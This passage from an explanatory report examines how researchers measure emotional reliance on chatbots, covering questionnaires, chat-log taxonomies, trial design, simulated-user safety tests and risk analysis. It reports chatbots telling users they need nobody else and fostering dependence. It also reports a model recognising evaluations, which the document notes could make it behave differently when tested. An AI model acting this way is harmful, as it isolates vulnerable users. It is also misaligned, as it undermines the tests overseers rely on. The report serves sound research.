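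The most widely used loneliness questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose 20 items include "There is no one I can turn to". *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022) reviewed eight such scales and found that all contain items that don't measure loneliness. The UCLA scale has two, one of which is "I am an outgoing person". Of the other 18, seven concern a lack of close ties and eleven concern a lack of wider company. Ruth's total score could therefore stay the same if she grew apart from her sister but joined a choir.

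Many researchers measure how people manage their emotions with the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire, which James Gross and Oliver John published in 2003. Its ten items cover only two strategies, reinterpreting a situation and hiding one's feelings, so it would not detect that a user had switched from calling a sister to opening an app. The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale includes a question about how many friends a user can talk to about private matters. It does not measure how often those conversations happen, so a friend still counts even if the user has not confided in them for six months.

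These scales were also written before today's chatbots existed, and their wording can be ambiguous for chatbot users. Someone who confides only in Replika may not know how to answer "I keep my emotions to myself" or "I lack companionship". Researchers can fix this by specifying other people in the question, but they then need to test the new wording.

Several newer questionnaires measure dependence on AI, mostly by adapting symptoms of addiction such as preoccupation and withdrawal. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) object in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* that these questionnaires usually combine different kinds of reliance in one score. A person who uses AI intensively for work can then score the same as one who uses it to cope with loneliness.

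The LLM-D12 scale measures instrumental and relationship dependency separately. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) developed it with 526 people in the UK. Six items measure instrumental dependency, which is reliance on AI for tasks and decisions ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions"). The other six measure relationship dependency ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion"). People rate each item from 1 to 6, with no neutral option, and the researchers don't treat a high score as a sign of a disorder.

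One LLM-D12 item describes using AI solely as a tool. Agreement is supposed to indicate low dependency, but answers to this item fit poorly with answers to the others. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) dropped it from the Turkish version, while the Spanish version keeps it, which complicates comparisons between countries. Agreeing with another item, about AI making social life more engaging, raises the dependency score even though it could describe a benefit.

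Other scales measure dependence more directly. One item in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reads "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI". But people mean different things by "dependent". In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 young adults who used chatbots every week. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. Participants mostly associated dependence with constant use, efficiency and handing over tasks, and those 74 typically disagreed that they used AI to manage their feelings. It is safer to ask about specific actions, such as whom someone told about their last quarrel.

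Random variation also limits what a questionnaire can show about one person. When 55 people answered the Turkish LLM-D12 twice, a week apart, their two total scores correlated at 0.70. *Hikikomori in the Middle East* cites a similar figure, 0.71, for the UCLA scale among older people. If nobody's dependence really changed that week, random variation alone gave the differences between people's two scores a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.70)), or 0.77 times that of the scores. Ruth's score would have to move by about 1.5 standard deviations (1.96 × 0.77) before researchers could be fairly sure she had changed. They can detect much smaller changes in the average score of thousands of people, because random errors largely cancel out.

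### Daily surveys and chat logs

Ecological momentary assessment prompts people for short reports during their daily lives, so it relies less on memory than questionnaires about the past month. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, combined frequent emoji mood reports with a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two weeks. It relied on self-reports because feelings show only weakly in text, and software for detecting them is still unreliable for tracking small changes.

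The timing of a survey also matters. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people filled in a diary after talking to AI for emotional support, answering 12 questions and uploading the conversation if they wished. This gives fresh detail about each conversation but misses the times when someone called a friend instead. To measure a habit, researchers should survey people after every upset, whether or not a chatbot was involved.

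Few people would answer such surveys daily for a year. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day study with three types of check-in each day. Five of the 24 participants withdrew, despite being offered up to $80. A long study could instead survey people daily for one week every few months.

Chat logs require no extra effort from users and can correct their mistaken impressions of their own behaviour. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's reported uses of AI with their donated chat logs. It calls a chatbot an "oracle" when someone asks it subjective personal questions. When an oracle role was among someone's three most common uses, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. A survey alone may underestimate how much people confide in chatbots.

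But one provider's logs are incomplete. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 76.5% of 408 people who donated ChatGPT logs also used another AI service more than once a month. If Ruth sends fewer messages to ChatGPT, she may have gone back to talking to her sister or switched to Claude. Researchers need her survey answers to know which happened.

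The questions must also stay the same throughout. In their Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues first asked participants to choose one main reason for using chatbots. A year later, they asked participants to rate each reason separately, because many had several. The new question was better, but the researchers couldn't directly compare the two sets of answers to see whether use for companionship had grown. They had to trace that change through participants' written descriptions of their chatbots.

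### Signs of overreliance in conversations

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed scheme for reading such logs, the Taxonomy of Relational Risks. It separates the way a person relies on a chatbot from any harm that follows, listing 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm to individuals, relationships or wider social life. A bad experience counts as harm only if it is linked to the chatbot. If Ruth writes that the chatbot's reply made her miserable, that counts as harm, but if she writes that her quarrel made her miserable, it doesn't.

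The researchers applied the scheme to conversations that Character.AI and Replika users had donated to an earlier study. They removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role play, in which people write as fictional characters, leaving 114 from 110 adults. Between three and five people labelled each transcript message by message, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority accepted. The table gives an invented example of each behaviour and the number of times the researchers found it:

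| Behaviour | What Ruth might write | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | "We argued about money again and I cried at work." | 608 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | "You're a real friend to me." | 457 |
| Trusting its personal advice | "Should I move out? You see these things clearly." | 201 |
| Depending on it emotionally | "I need you to calm me down." | 178 |
| Deferring to it about feelings | "Tell me whether I'm right to be angry." | 87 |
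| Distress when it leaves its role | "Stop sounding like a help desk!" | 42 |
| Catching its apparent emotions | "Now you've made me nervous too." | 32 |
| Distress at the thought of losing it | "I'm scared the next update will erase you." | 27 |
| Making it part of one's identity | "I wouldn't be me without you." | 26 |
| Distress after a conflict with it | "What you said last night really hurt." | 24 |
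| Claiming that it is unique | "Nobody else understands me." | 16 |
| Feeling less alone | "The flat feels less empty when we talk." | 7 |
| Needing other people less | "I don't bother ringing my sister now." | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | "I've deleted you twice, and here I am again." | 1 |

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). The 63.2% doesn't mean that most users were overreliant, because 62% of all the instances were sharing private matters or treating the AI as a companion, and Nguyen and colleagues don't regard either as a problem in itself. Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any of the behaviours, and five transcripts contained 61% of those messages. The emotional signs that OpenAI's classifiers found in ChatGPT conversations were also very unevenly spread.

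The 10.5% figure also requires careful interpretation. The list of harms includes dependency and attachment, which overlap with the behaviours on the other list, so some of the link between overreliance and harm comes from the definitions. The researchers also counted unpleasant feelings as harm. One woman felt bad after a conversation made her realise she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, but that realisation may have been good for the relationship. On the other hand, people may have suffered harm that they never mentioned to the chatbot.

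The transcripts are of little use for studying slow change. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median history covered a tenth of a day, although a few covered many months. To see a habit form, researchers would need to apply the same labels to a year of each person's conversations.

Reading that many conversations by hand is impractical, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three openly available language models could find the behaviours, using 24 combinations of models and instructions. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination reached their standard, an F1 score of 0.70. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Choosing the best of 24 results on the same data inflates the scores, and the examples of some behaviours came from only two to four transcripts.

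No combination found any case of users needing other people less or returning compulsively. These behaviours are the closest to overreliance, but they were also the rarest, and people may seldom mention them to a chatbot. Phone records, times of use and survey questions are more likely to reveal them.

The tests also used one real case for every four other messages, whereas real cases are much rarer in ordinary conversation. The best detector of emotional dependence found 77.5% of cases and wrongly flagged about 5% of other messages. At those rates, in the full set of 12,726 user messages, which had 178 cases, it would flag about 138 messages correctly and 635 wrongly, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct. The true share may be higher, because half of the other messages in the test showed a related behaviour and were unusually easy to confuse with emotional dependence. Even so,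 like OpenAI's classifiers, such a detector is better suited to large groups than to individuals.

### A year-long trial, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether a warmer version of its assistant changes emotional habits. Researchers could find out as follows:

1. Fix the question in advance. They publish the main outcome, such as the share of recent upsets that people took to another person, along with the planned analysis and the smallest effect that would matter. This stops them from picking the most striking of dozens of results afterwards.
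2. Measure everyone before anything changes. Participants answer the questionnaires and a week of daily surveys. The study includes new users, whose habits with the chatbot have yet to form, as well as long-standing ones.
3. Assign the versions at random. Half of the participants get the warmer version and half keep the old one. The company gives both groups any other update, such as a better model or a safety fix, so that warmth remains the only difference.
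4. Repeat the measurements after 1, 6 and 12 months. The one-month results can be compared with earlier trials, and the later ones show whether an effect grows or fades. The last survey falls in the same season as the first, so a lonely winter won't look like an effect of time.
5. Keep following people who stop using the chatbot, and analyse them in their original group. If the warmer version drives away the people it upsets, a comparison of the remaining users would make it look harmless.
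6. Take the chatbot away. After the 12-month survey, the researchers ask a random half of each group to go without AI for two weeks, excusing anyone for whom this might be unsafe. Daily surveys show whether Ruth rings her sister again or struggles to settle. Another survey a month later shows whether any change lasts.
7. Limit dropout and check what it did. The researchers pay people for answering surveys, not for using the chatbot, and remind those who don't reply. The loneliness trial in *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages* sent up to three weekly reminders. The researchers also check for uneven dropout with Lee bounds, as Fréget and colleagues planned to do.

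Another group that went without a chatbot for the year would show the effect of the chatbot itself, but many regular users would refuse to join that group.

### How many people does it need?

The size of the trial depends mainly on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. They usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting an effect that exists. The calculation for two equal groups has three steps:

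1. With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(2/n) standard deviations.
2. A difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all.
3. So the effect d equals 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.80² / d², or about 15.7 / d².

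| Smallest effect to detect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | about 325 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.06 | about 4,360 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

The 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues had about 327 people per topic type, so a simple comparison of two topics could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 or more. The trial found no significant difference in loneliness, but that doesn't rule out an effect of 0.06, the size that Fréget and colleagues designed their trial to detect.

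Dropout raises the number of people a trial must recruit. Zhang and colleagues reached only 37% of their participants again after a year. At that rate, a trial would have to start with almost 11,800 people in each group for 4,360 to finish. Researchers can reduce the number who must finish by measuring everyone at the start and adjusting for those scores. If scores a year apart have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls by a quarter, to about 3,270 in each group.

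Detecting harm that is concentrated in a few people would take far more participants. If a new feature makes one user in 100 worse by one standard deviation and affects nobody else, the average moves by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the trial needs 157,000 people in each group. Counting the people who cross a threshold, such as failing to cut down their use despite lost sleep or neglected friends, is more efficient. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in that share takes about 3,800 people in each group. The trial should therefore plan to measure both the average change and the share of people who cross the threshold.

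### Who holds the data?

Providers have access to users and their logs, and can assign versions at random. Outside researchers usually depend on people to donate their conversations, and many don't. In an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues received chat histories from 237. They corrected for differences between donors and non-donors with a Heckman selection model, which estimates who is likely to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction is only as good as that estimate. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* found that donors and non-donors used ChatGPT about equally often, but people with painful or embarrassing conversations may still be the least willing to share them.

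Donated files can also be incomplete. Of the 167 people who agreed to share conversations for the study Nguyen and colleagues drew on, 37 supplied only screenshots of fragments. An easy way to export complete, dated histories would help researchers even if the provider took no other part in their study.

For the year-long trial, the company and an independent team could divide the work. The company would assign the versions, run agreed detectors on its own servers and give the team only each participant's counts, labelled with a code number. The team would hold the survey answers and publish the results without needing the company's approval. This would keep survey answers about loneliness from the company and private details such as Ruth's quarrels from the researchers. The researchers would still need some participants to share full conversations to check the detectors' accuracy.

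Ruth can consent for herself but not for her partner, whose behaviour she discusses throughout her conversations. Nguyen and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that researchers collect and keep no more text than they need. They paraphrased the messages they published and ran their models on their own machines, so no conversation went to an outside AI company.

Consent to the trial is also difficult, because people who know it concerns warmth may answer differently. Researchers could tell participants that the chatbot's manner may change for a year, then explain the details at the end. Participants should be able to leave at any time and have their data deleted, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial if one group is coming to serious harm.

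Nguyen and colleagues also warn that monitoring for overreliance could become surveillance, especially if a company stores the results in user profiles or uses them to increase engagement. Such monitoring identifies people who can't do without a chatbot, who are also the customers least likely to cancel. The trial's contract should therefore forbid the company from using the results for marketing or personalisation.

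## Can tests before release reveal harms that take months to appear?

A year-long trial can show whether a chatbot changes people's habits, but participants will already have experienced any harm by the time it ends, so developers would rather find out before release. Many safety tests give a chatbot one message, or a short fixed conversation, and check whether the next reply breaks a rule. This works well when a single reply can do the damage, as with instructions for making a weapon.

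Habits, by contrast, form over many conversations. Suppose that each time Ruth takes a quarrel to the chatbot, she becomes two percentage points less likely to ring her sister after the next one. Over 25 quarrels, or about six months, the chance falls from 80% to 30%. Every reply may have been kind and sensible, and a reviewer who read any one of them would pass it. But none of the 25 mentioned her sister, and a reviewer can't see that pattern from a single reply.

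Some researchers therefore use a simulated user, a second language model that plays a person with a given history and talks to the chatbot for many turns. Another model, called the judge, scores the chatbot's replies. Researchers can produce a month's worth of conversation this way without waiting a month or putting anyone at risk.

### How TSJ simulates a month

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulation called TSJ, named after its three parts, Theater, Stage and Judge.

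Theater writes the scenes from a library of characters, products and events, mixing ordinary days with moments designed to elicit a bad reply from the chatbot. Each day a model writes three possible scenes, and the software picks one through a partly random race. A scene usually advances faster if it suits the character's current urges and slower if the character has reasons to avoid it, but half of the time the speeds are random, to imitate chance events. After each day, a model condenses the conversation into a short memory. The next day, the simulated user and the chatbot both receive the three most relevant memories.

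Stage simulates the user and represents their state of mind as numbers between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety. At the end of each day, a model reads the conversation and raises or lowers each number by at most 0.2, so loneliness can rise from 0.7 to the maximum of 1 in two days. Another model turns the numbers into an inner monologue, which shapes what the simulated user says. The chatbot's replies on Monday can therefore change what the user says on Tuesday.

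The judge, GPT-4.1, scores each day's replies from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). If a day scores 0 or 1, the judge looks back for earlier replies that led to the problem and takes a point off those days. For instance, if a chatbot goes along with a child's hostile remark on day 2 and produces something openly harmful on day 5, day 2 loses a point. This is a sensible way to trace slow harm, but the same reply would not lose a point in a trial where nothing went wrong later.

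Shen and colleagues tested six models on 24 risk dimensions, six for each of four age groups between 3 and 29. Each dimension had three simulated users, with low, moderate and high psychological vulnerability. They ran 432 trials (6 × 24 × 3), each covering 30 simulated days with up to seven exchanges a day.

### Falling below the first day

The main measure is the share of trials whose average score so far is at least as high as their score on day 1. Here are four invented trials after four days:

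| Trial | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average | At or above day 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | No |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | No |

The share starts at 100% by definition. It drops to 75% on day 2, when D falls below its starting score, and to 50% on day 3, when B does. Trial B counts as a decline even though its replies are the safest of the four, and C counts as a success because it started with a low score. Likewise, in the real results, GPT-5 had the highest average safety of the six models, but only 43.1% of its trials were at or above their first-day score on day 30, compared with 55.6% for GPT-4o.

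Averaged over the six models, 47% of trials still had an average score at or above their first-day score on day 30. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety. But this share can fall even if a chatbot never gets worse. If a chatbot had a 98% chance of scoring 4 each day and otherwise scored 3, only about 57% of its trials would still meet that standard after 30 days, because a single 3 would keep an average that started at 4 below 4 from then on. The fall to 47% may therefore partly reflect ordinary daily variation. Comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would test more directly whether replies deteriorated.

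### Why 20 days?

The share had nearly stopped falling by day 20, and it dropped only another 1.39 percentage points by day 30. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend simulating about 20 days or more. Twenty days is 140 exchanges at seven a day.

The curve would tend to flatten anyway, because each new day counts for less in a running average. Day 2 makes up half of the average and day 21 less than a twentieth. Measurements that stop at day 30 also can't reveal what would happen in the third month. Nor does a simulated day have a fixed relation to a real one. The daily cap of 0.2 lets a simulated user go from no loneliness to the maximum in five days, a pace that isn't based on measurements of people. The finding is useful for deciding how long to run TSJ, but it doesn't mean that harm to people appears within three weeks.

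### Who fared worst

Moderately vulnerable users sometimes fared worse than highly vulnerable ones. Averaged over the month, the share of trials at or above their first-day score was 52.9% for moderate vulnerability, 53.6% for low and 56.5% for high. Each figure is based on 144 trials, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. On the safety scores themselves, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, while the other four models did better.

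The clearest case was intimacy with adolescents, where all six models scored lowest with the moderately vulnerable user. Shen and colleagues suggest that open distress triggers a chatbot's safeguards, whereas hints and gradually testing boundaries do not. That is plausible, and would matter for someone like Ruth, who never writes anything alarming. But that dimension had only one moderately vulnerable character, so all six models may have been responding to something peculiar to that character.

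The models got some of their lowest scores on matters close to emotional habits. With users aged 19 to 29, they averaged 1.92 out of 4 for encouraging independence and 2.06 for helping users connect with other people. But weaknesses in handling emotional dependence mostly appeared early in the simulation, so a short test would have caught many of them. Simulating more weeks helped less here than it did for risks such as misplaced trust in the chatbot.

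### Shorter tests with more pressure

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter conversations but tested ten models, including newer ones. Each of its 1,300 settings has a simulated user, a companion character to suit that user, and a situation that invites one of 13 kinds of harm, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. The simulated user tries to provoke the harm, and the chatbot isn't told what the test is about. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn ones. Of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, 84% began with a safe reply, so a test of first replies would have missed them.

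A longer conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to give an unsafe reply. If every turn carried the same independent 9.8% risk, 51% of seven-turn conversations would be unsafe (1 − 0.902⁷). The actual figure was far lower, so the rise doesn't show that chatbots become less careful as a conversation goes on. Results varied more between models than between conversation lengths. Across all four lengths tested, GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 3.8% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%. Even Luna was unsafe in 27% of conversations about infidelity, so a model can be safe in general and still handle relationships badly. None of the 13 categories covers emotional dependence, and seven turns is less than one evening's conversation.

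In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the live Replika and Character.AI apps, but a developer could use the same method before release. They wrote nine personas who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. On Replika, the personas first had 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges so that the app wouldn't treat them as new users. The personas then went through 25 risky scenarios, and another model checked that each message stayed in character before it was sent.

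The judge marked 15.2% of Replika's replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's as harmful. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, which was often harmless. But when a persona announced a risky plan, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. In the scenario where a depressed persona withdraws from other people, 46.9% of all replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

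These rates are rough. The judge, GPT-5, matched human labels on 86.8% of 250 replies, but if people found harm in about 15% of replies, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have matched them 85% of the time.

### What developers test

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* and *GPT-5.1 System Card* describe the emotional reliance test that the company announced in October 2025. The test checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence.

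OpenAI now also tests its chatbot in long conversations with simulated users who respond to what it says. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with company policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1% on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the ChatGPT model it replaced. The company didn't consider that difference statistically significant. It designed the conversations to be difficult, so ordinary users should see far fewer violations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

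A separate test covers conversations with teenagers, where the rules are stricter. ChatGPT is not supposed to engage in romantic role play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on the emotional reliance part of that test, about the same as earlier models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes mental health tests on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating.

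OpenAI's simulated conversations can detect a chatbot that starts encouraging dependence at the tenth message. But the score still counts violations message by message, so a chatbot that comforted Ruth after 25 quarrels and never mentioned her sister might score 100%.

### Do simulated scores say anything about people?

The simulated users are language models, and how they change depends on their designers' assumptions and another model's predictions about how people change. In TSJ, a simulated user grows more attached because a model predicts from the conversation that a person would. If those predictions are wrong about what makes people dependent, running the simulation for longer won't correct them. The simulation can show how a chatbot treats someone who is becoming dependent, but not whether the chatbot would make a real person dependent.

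Some models also have more than one role in the same test. In TSJ, GPT-4o plays the youngest and oldest groups of users and is one of the six models tested, and the judge comes from the same company. In CompanionSafe, Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the users and is also tested. Liao and colleagues chose it to play the users because it provoked the most failures, which is reasonable for a stress test but makes the results a poor guide to ordinary use. A model might respond unusually well, or badly, to a user whose writing resembles its own. Judges may also share the chatbots' bias towards validating users, since developers commonly train both on human ratings. Repeating a test with different models as user and judge would show how much the results depend on these choices.

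Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings helps with its biases. Three experts rescored 100 TSJ episodes without seeing the judge's scores, and the agreement was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge in CompanionSafe reached 0.95 on a simpler choice between safe and unsafe. But these figures show only that the judge's scores are similar to people's, and people can be wrong about which replies cause harm. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmest chatbot didn't create the most attachment, though many people would have guessed it would.

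A chatbot may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. When OpenAI simulated coding work for its own staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Nobody knows whether the same happens in emotional conversations, but a simulated user who has a crisis every few days might well look like a test.

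None of these papers and system cards compares simulated scores with later changes in real users. OpenAI comes closest, by checking the chatbot's own behaviour in both simulated and real conversations. In simulated self-harm conversations, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the previous model, a statistically significant fall. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, or such conversations may have been too rare in the live test to reveal it. Anthropic tested whether its model could run influence campaigns and called a worrying score inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

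A little evidence suggests that simulations resemble reality in some respects. Liao and colleagues trained a detector on the failures in their simulated conversations, then tested it on real conversations with AI companions. On one set, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.59, up from 0.30 before training. It had scored 0.77 on simulated conversations, so only part of what it learned carried over. Researchers including Ibrahim have also checked a simulated-user test of humanlike behaviour against real participants' impressions, but an impression formed in one chat is much easier to predict than a habit formed over a year.

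For now, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If a chatbot tells a depressed user that they need nobody else, it has a fault worth fixing, even if the test user is unrealistic. But a chatbot that passes may still change people's habits in ways the test's designers didn't think of.

### How to validate a simulation

Researchers could start by testing simulations against trials whose results they already know. A simulation meant to predict attachment should show it peaking at the second-warmest of the five chatbot versions that Kirk and colleagues tested. The simulation should also show no detectable effect of warmth on loneliness after a month. The trial must be absent from the training data of the models that play the users and the judge, or they could repeat the published results.

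A stronger test would make the predictions in advance:

1. A company prepares five versions of its chatbot that differ in warmth, in how readily they agree, or in how often they mention other people.
2. An independent team runs the simulation on each version and publishes a predicted ranking, from least to most harmful.
3. The company randomly assigns the versions to consenting adults, leaving out any that the simulation shows to be dangerous.
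4. After 6 and 12 months, the researchers measure what people do, such as the share of recent upsets they took to another person.
5. They compare the predicted ranking with the actual one.

Using five versions makes a correct ranking less likely to be luck, since guessing would rank five correctly only once in 120 tries, compared with half the time for two. Almost 22,000 people would have to finish the trial for it to detect differences of 0.06 standard deviations between any two versions. Nobody could ethically run it on young children, for whom simulation is most attractive, so developers would have to extrapolate from adults or follow families who already use such products.

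The researchers should also score single replies from each version and check how well those scores predict the human results. If the scores predict them as well as the 30-day simulation does, the longer simulation doesn't improve the prediction.

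## What should a risk analysis of an empathetic chatbot contain?

A company can use trials and simulations to learn how its chatbot might affect people, but it also needs a risk analysis to decide whether to release it. This is a written account of what could go wrong, for whom, how badly and how often, what the company will do about it, and what people gain from the chatbot. Suppose a company with a million users plans to make its general-purpose assistant warmer and let it remember earlier conversations. It should finish the analysis before the release and revise it for as long as people use the product.

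Makers of medical devices already have a procedure for analysing risks, the international standard ISO 14971. AAMI (2019), which publishes the American edition, notes that companies can also apply it to other products. Jos van Vroonhoven explains its main terms in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

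In Ruth's case, the hazard might be the chatbot's tendency to take her side. The hazardous situation arises when she types in a one-sided account of a quarrel with her partner. The harm occurs if they never make up.

### How people will really use it

The company intends its assistant for drafting, coding and answering questions, and those uses alone carry hardly any emotional hazards. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use they didn't intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Telling the assistant about a bad day fits that definition, even though the user has done nothing wrong.

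Companies can now foresee that users will confide in general-purpose assistants. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, a term that included general-purpose assistants. The most popular was ChatGPT, which 78% used. Their main reason for using AI companions was to get advice, and only about 5% mentioned romance or sex, but just over half had confided something serious to an AI at least once. Alexander Laffer, who contributed to the IEEE standard for AI companions, points out in the University of Winchester's *Alex helps design ethical standards to protect public from negative relationships* (2026) that a system can mimic empathy even if nobody designed it to.

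The company should describe how several foreseeable uses would unfold over months. In one, a user asks for help with an apology, then confides in the assistant after every quarrel for a year. Others might involve a 14-year-old who gives a false age, a widower who talks to the assistant every night, and someone thinking about suicide.

Next, the analysis should count the people exposed and describe how use varies among them, since a low average can hide a few very heavy users. It should include counts of teenagers, people in severe distress, people with few human ties, and long-term users attached to the current version. Evidence is most limited for some of these groups. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang says a follow-up to the 28-day ChatGPT trial could recruit people who are already severely lonely or depressed.

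The analysis should also convert small percentages into numbers of people. In McStay's survey, two-thirds of the teenagers said AI had no effect on their friendships, while 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with it. If the company had 100,000 teenage users like these, 7,000 would be withdrawing. The survey can't show that AI caused the withdrawal, but the number is large enough to investigate.

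Some people who never use the product are also exposed to its risks. Ruth's partner lives with the results of the advice she gets, and her sister may lose a confidante.

### From hazard to harm

For each hazard, the analysis should set out the steps that could lead to harm. For displaced contact, they might be:

1. Ruth gets sympathy from the chatbot within seconds.
2. She doesn't ring her sister that night.
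3. The same thing happens after most quarrels.
4. Her sister, who hears less from her, confides less in return.
5. When Ruth falls seriously ill, she has nobody she feels able to ask for help.

Experiments support the first step well. There is some evidence for the second and third, and almost none for the last two. The analysis should state how strong the evidence is for each step, so that readers don't mistake a plausible story for an established one and the company knows what to study next.

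One hazard can cause several kinds of harm, and van Vroonhoven advises assessing each separately. A chatbot that agrees too readily might prolong one user's quarrel and endorse another user's plan for suicide. These harms differ so much in severity and likelihood that a single score for "sycophancy" would be useless.

Some features are risky for the same reason they help. The think tank AIBM (2025) argues that the memory and responsiveness that make AI companions feel supportive can also crowd out real relationships and reinforce avoidant coping (dodging a problem instead of facing it). Other features offer users little benefit. Scientific American reports that some companion apps wait a random time before replying, which creates the kind of irregular reward that keeps people hooked.

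A risk analysis under ISO 14971 estimates the severity and probability of each harm. For emotional habits, a company should also record how long the harm lasts and whether it can be undone. A miserable evening may feel as bad at the time as losing a friend, but the effects of losing a friend last longer and may be hard to reverse.

The table applies this to six main risks. The severity and strength ratings are judgements based on the evidence, not measurements. For crises, the evidence includes a Stanford policy brief's conclusion that chatbots don't reliably respond well to people in crisis.

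| Risk | Hazard in the chatbot | Severity, duration and reversibility | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing reliance | Warmth, constant availability, replies that delay a goodbye | Usually mild, sometimes serious; may last months; most people can stop after a few weeks, but nobody knows about years | In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions raised sadness at parting by 6 points out of 100 | Moderate for attachment, weak for overreliance |
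| Displaced contact | Instant answers and sympathy that never point towards other people | Small for most people; builds up slowly; at least partly reversible | People who gave up AI for two weeks saw others more; French adults assigned daily personal talks with AI ate alone more often | Moderate for a small effect, weak for lost friendships |
| Avoided or rehearsed distress | Soothing that replaces action, or repeated validation of the same complaint | Mild to moderate; a missed chance to act may be permanent | Emotional topics left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than political ones | Weak, because no trial measured avoidance or brooding directly |
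| Unrepaired quarrels | Taking the user's side after hearing one account | Moderate; permanent if the relationship ends | In live chats, flattered users were half a point less willing to make amends, on a seven-point scale, than criticised ones | Strong for intentions just afterwards, absent for what happens to relationships |
| Loss of the chatbot | Sudden updates, removed features, closure | Moderate to severe; weeks or longer; a company can reverse an update more easily than a closure | Forum posts showed more anxiety and suicidal thoughts after disruptions | Moderate that some users suffer, weak on how many |
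| Mishandled crisis | Missing signs of danger or supporting a harmful plan | Possibly fatal; irreversible | Simulated users received harmful replies; lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to deaths | Strong that bad replies occur, weak on how often they cause harm |

A risk may be high even if the evidence for it is rated weak. For example, the evidence on avoided distress is weak mainly because researchers have hardly studied it. And a company doesn't need to know how often mishandled crises cause deaths before it tries to prevent those deaths.

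### A worked estimate

To estimate how common a harm will be, a company can multiply the number of people exposed by the extra risk to each. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 8% of British adults sought companionship or emotional support from AI weekly. At that rate, a company with a million users would have 80,000 people exposed.

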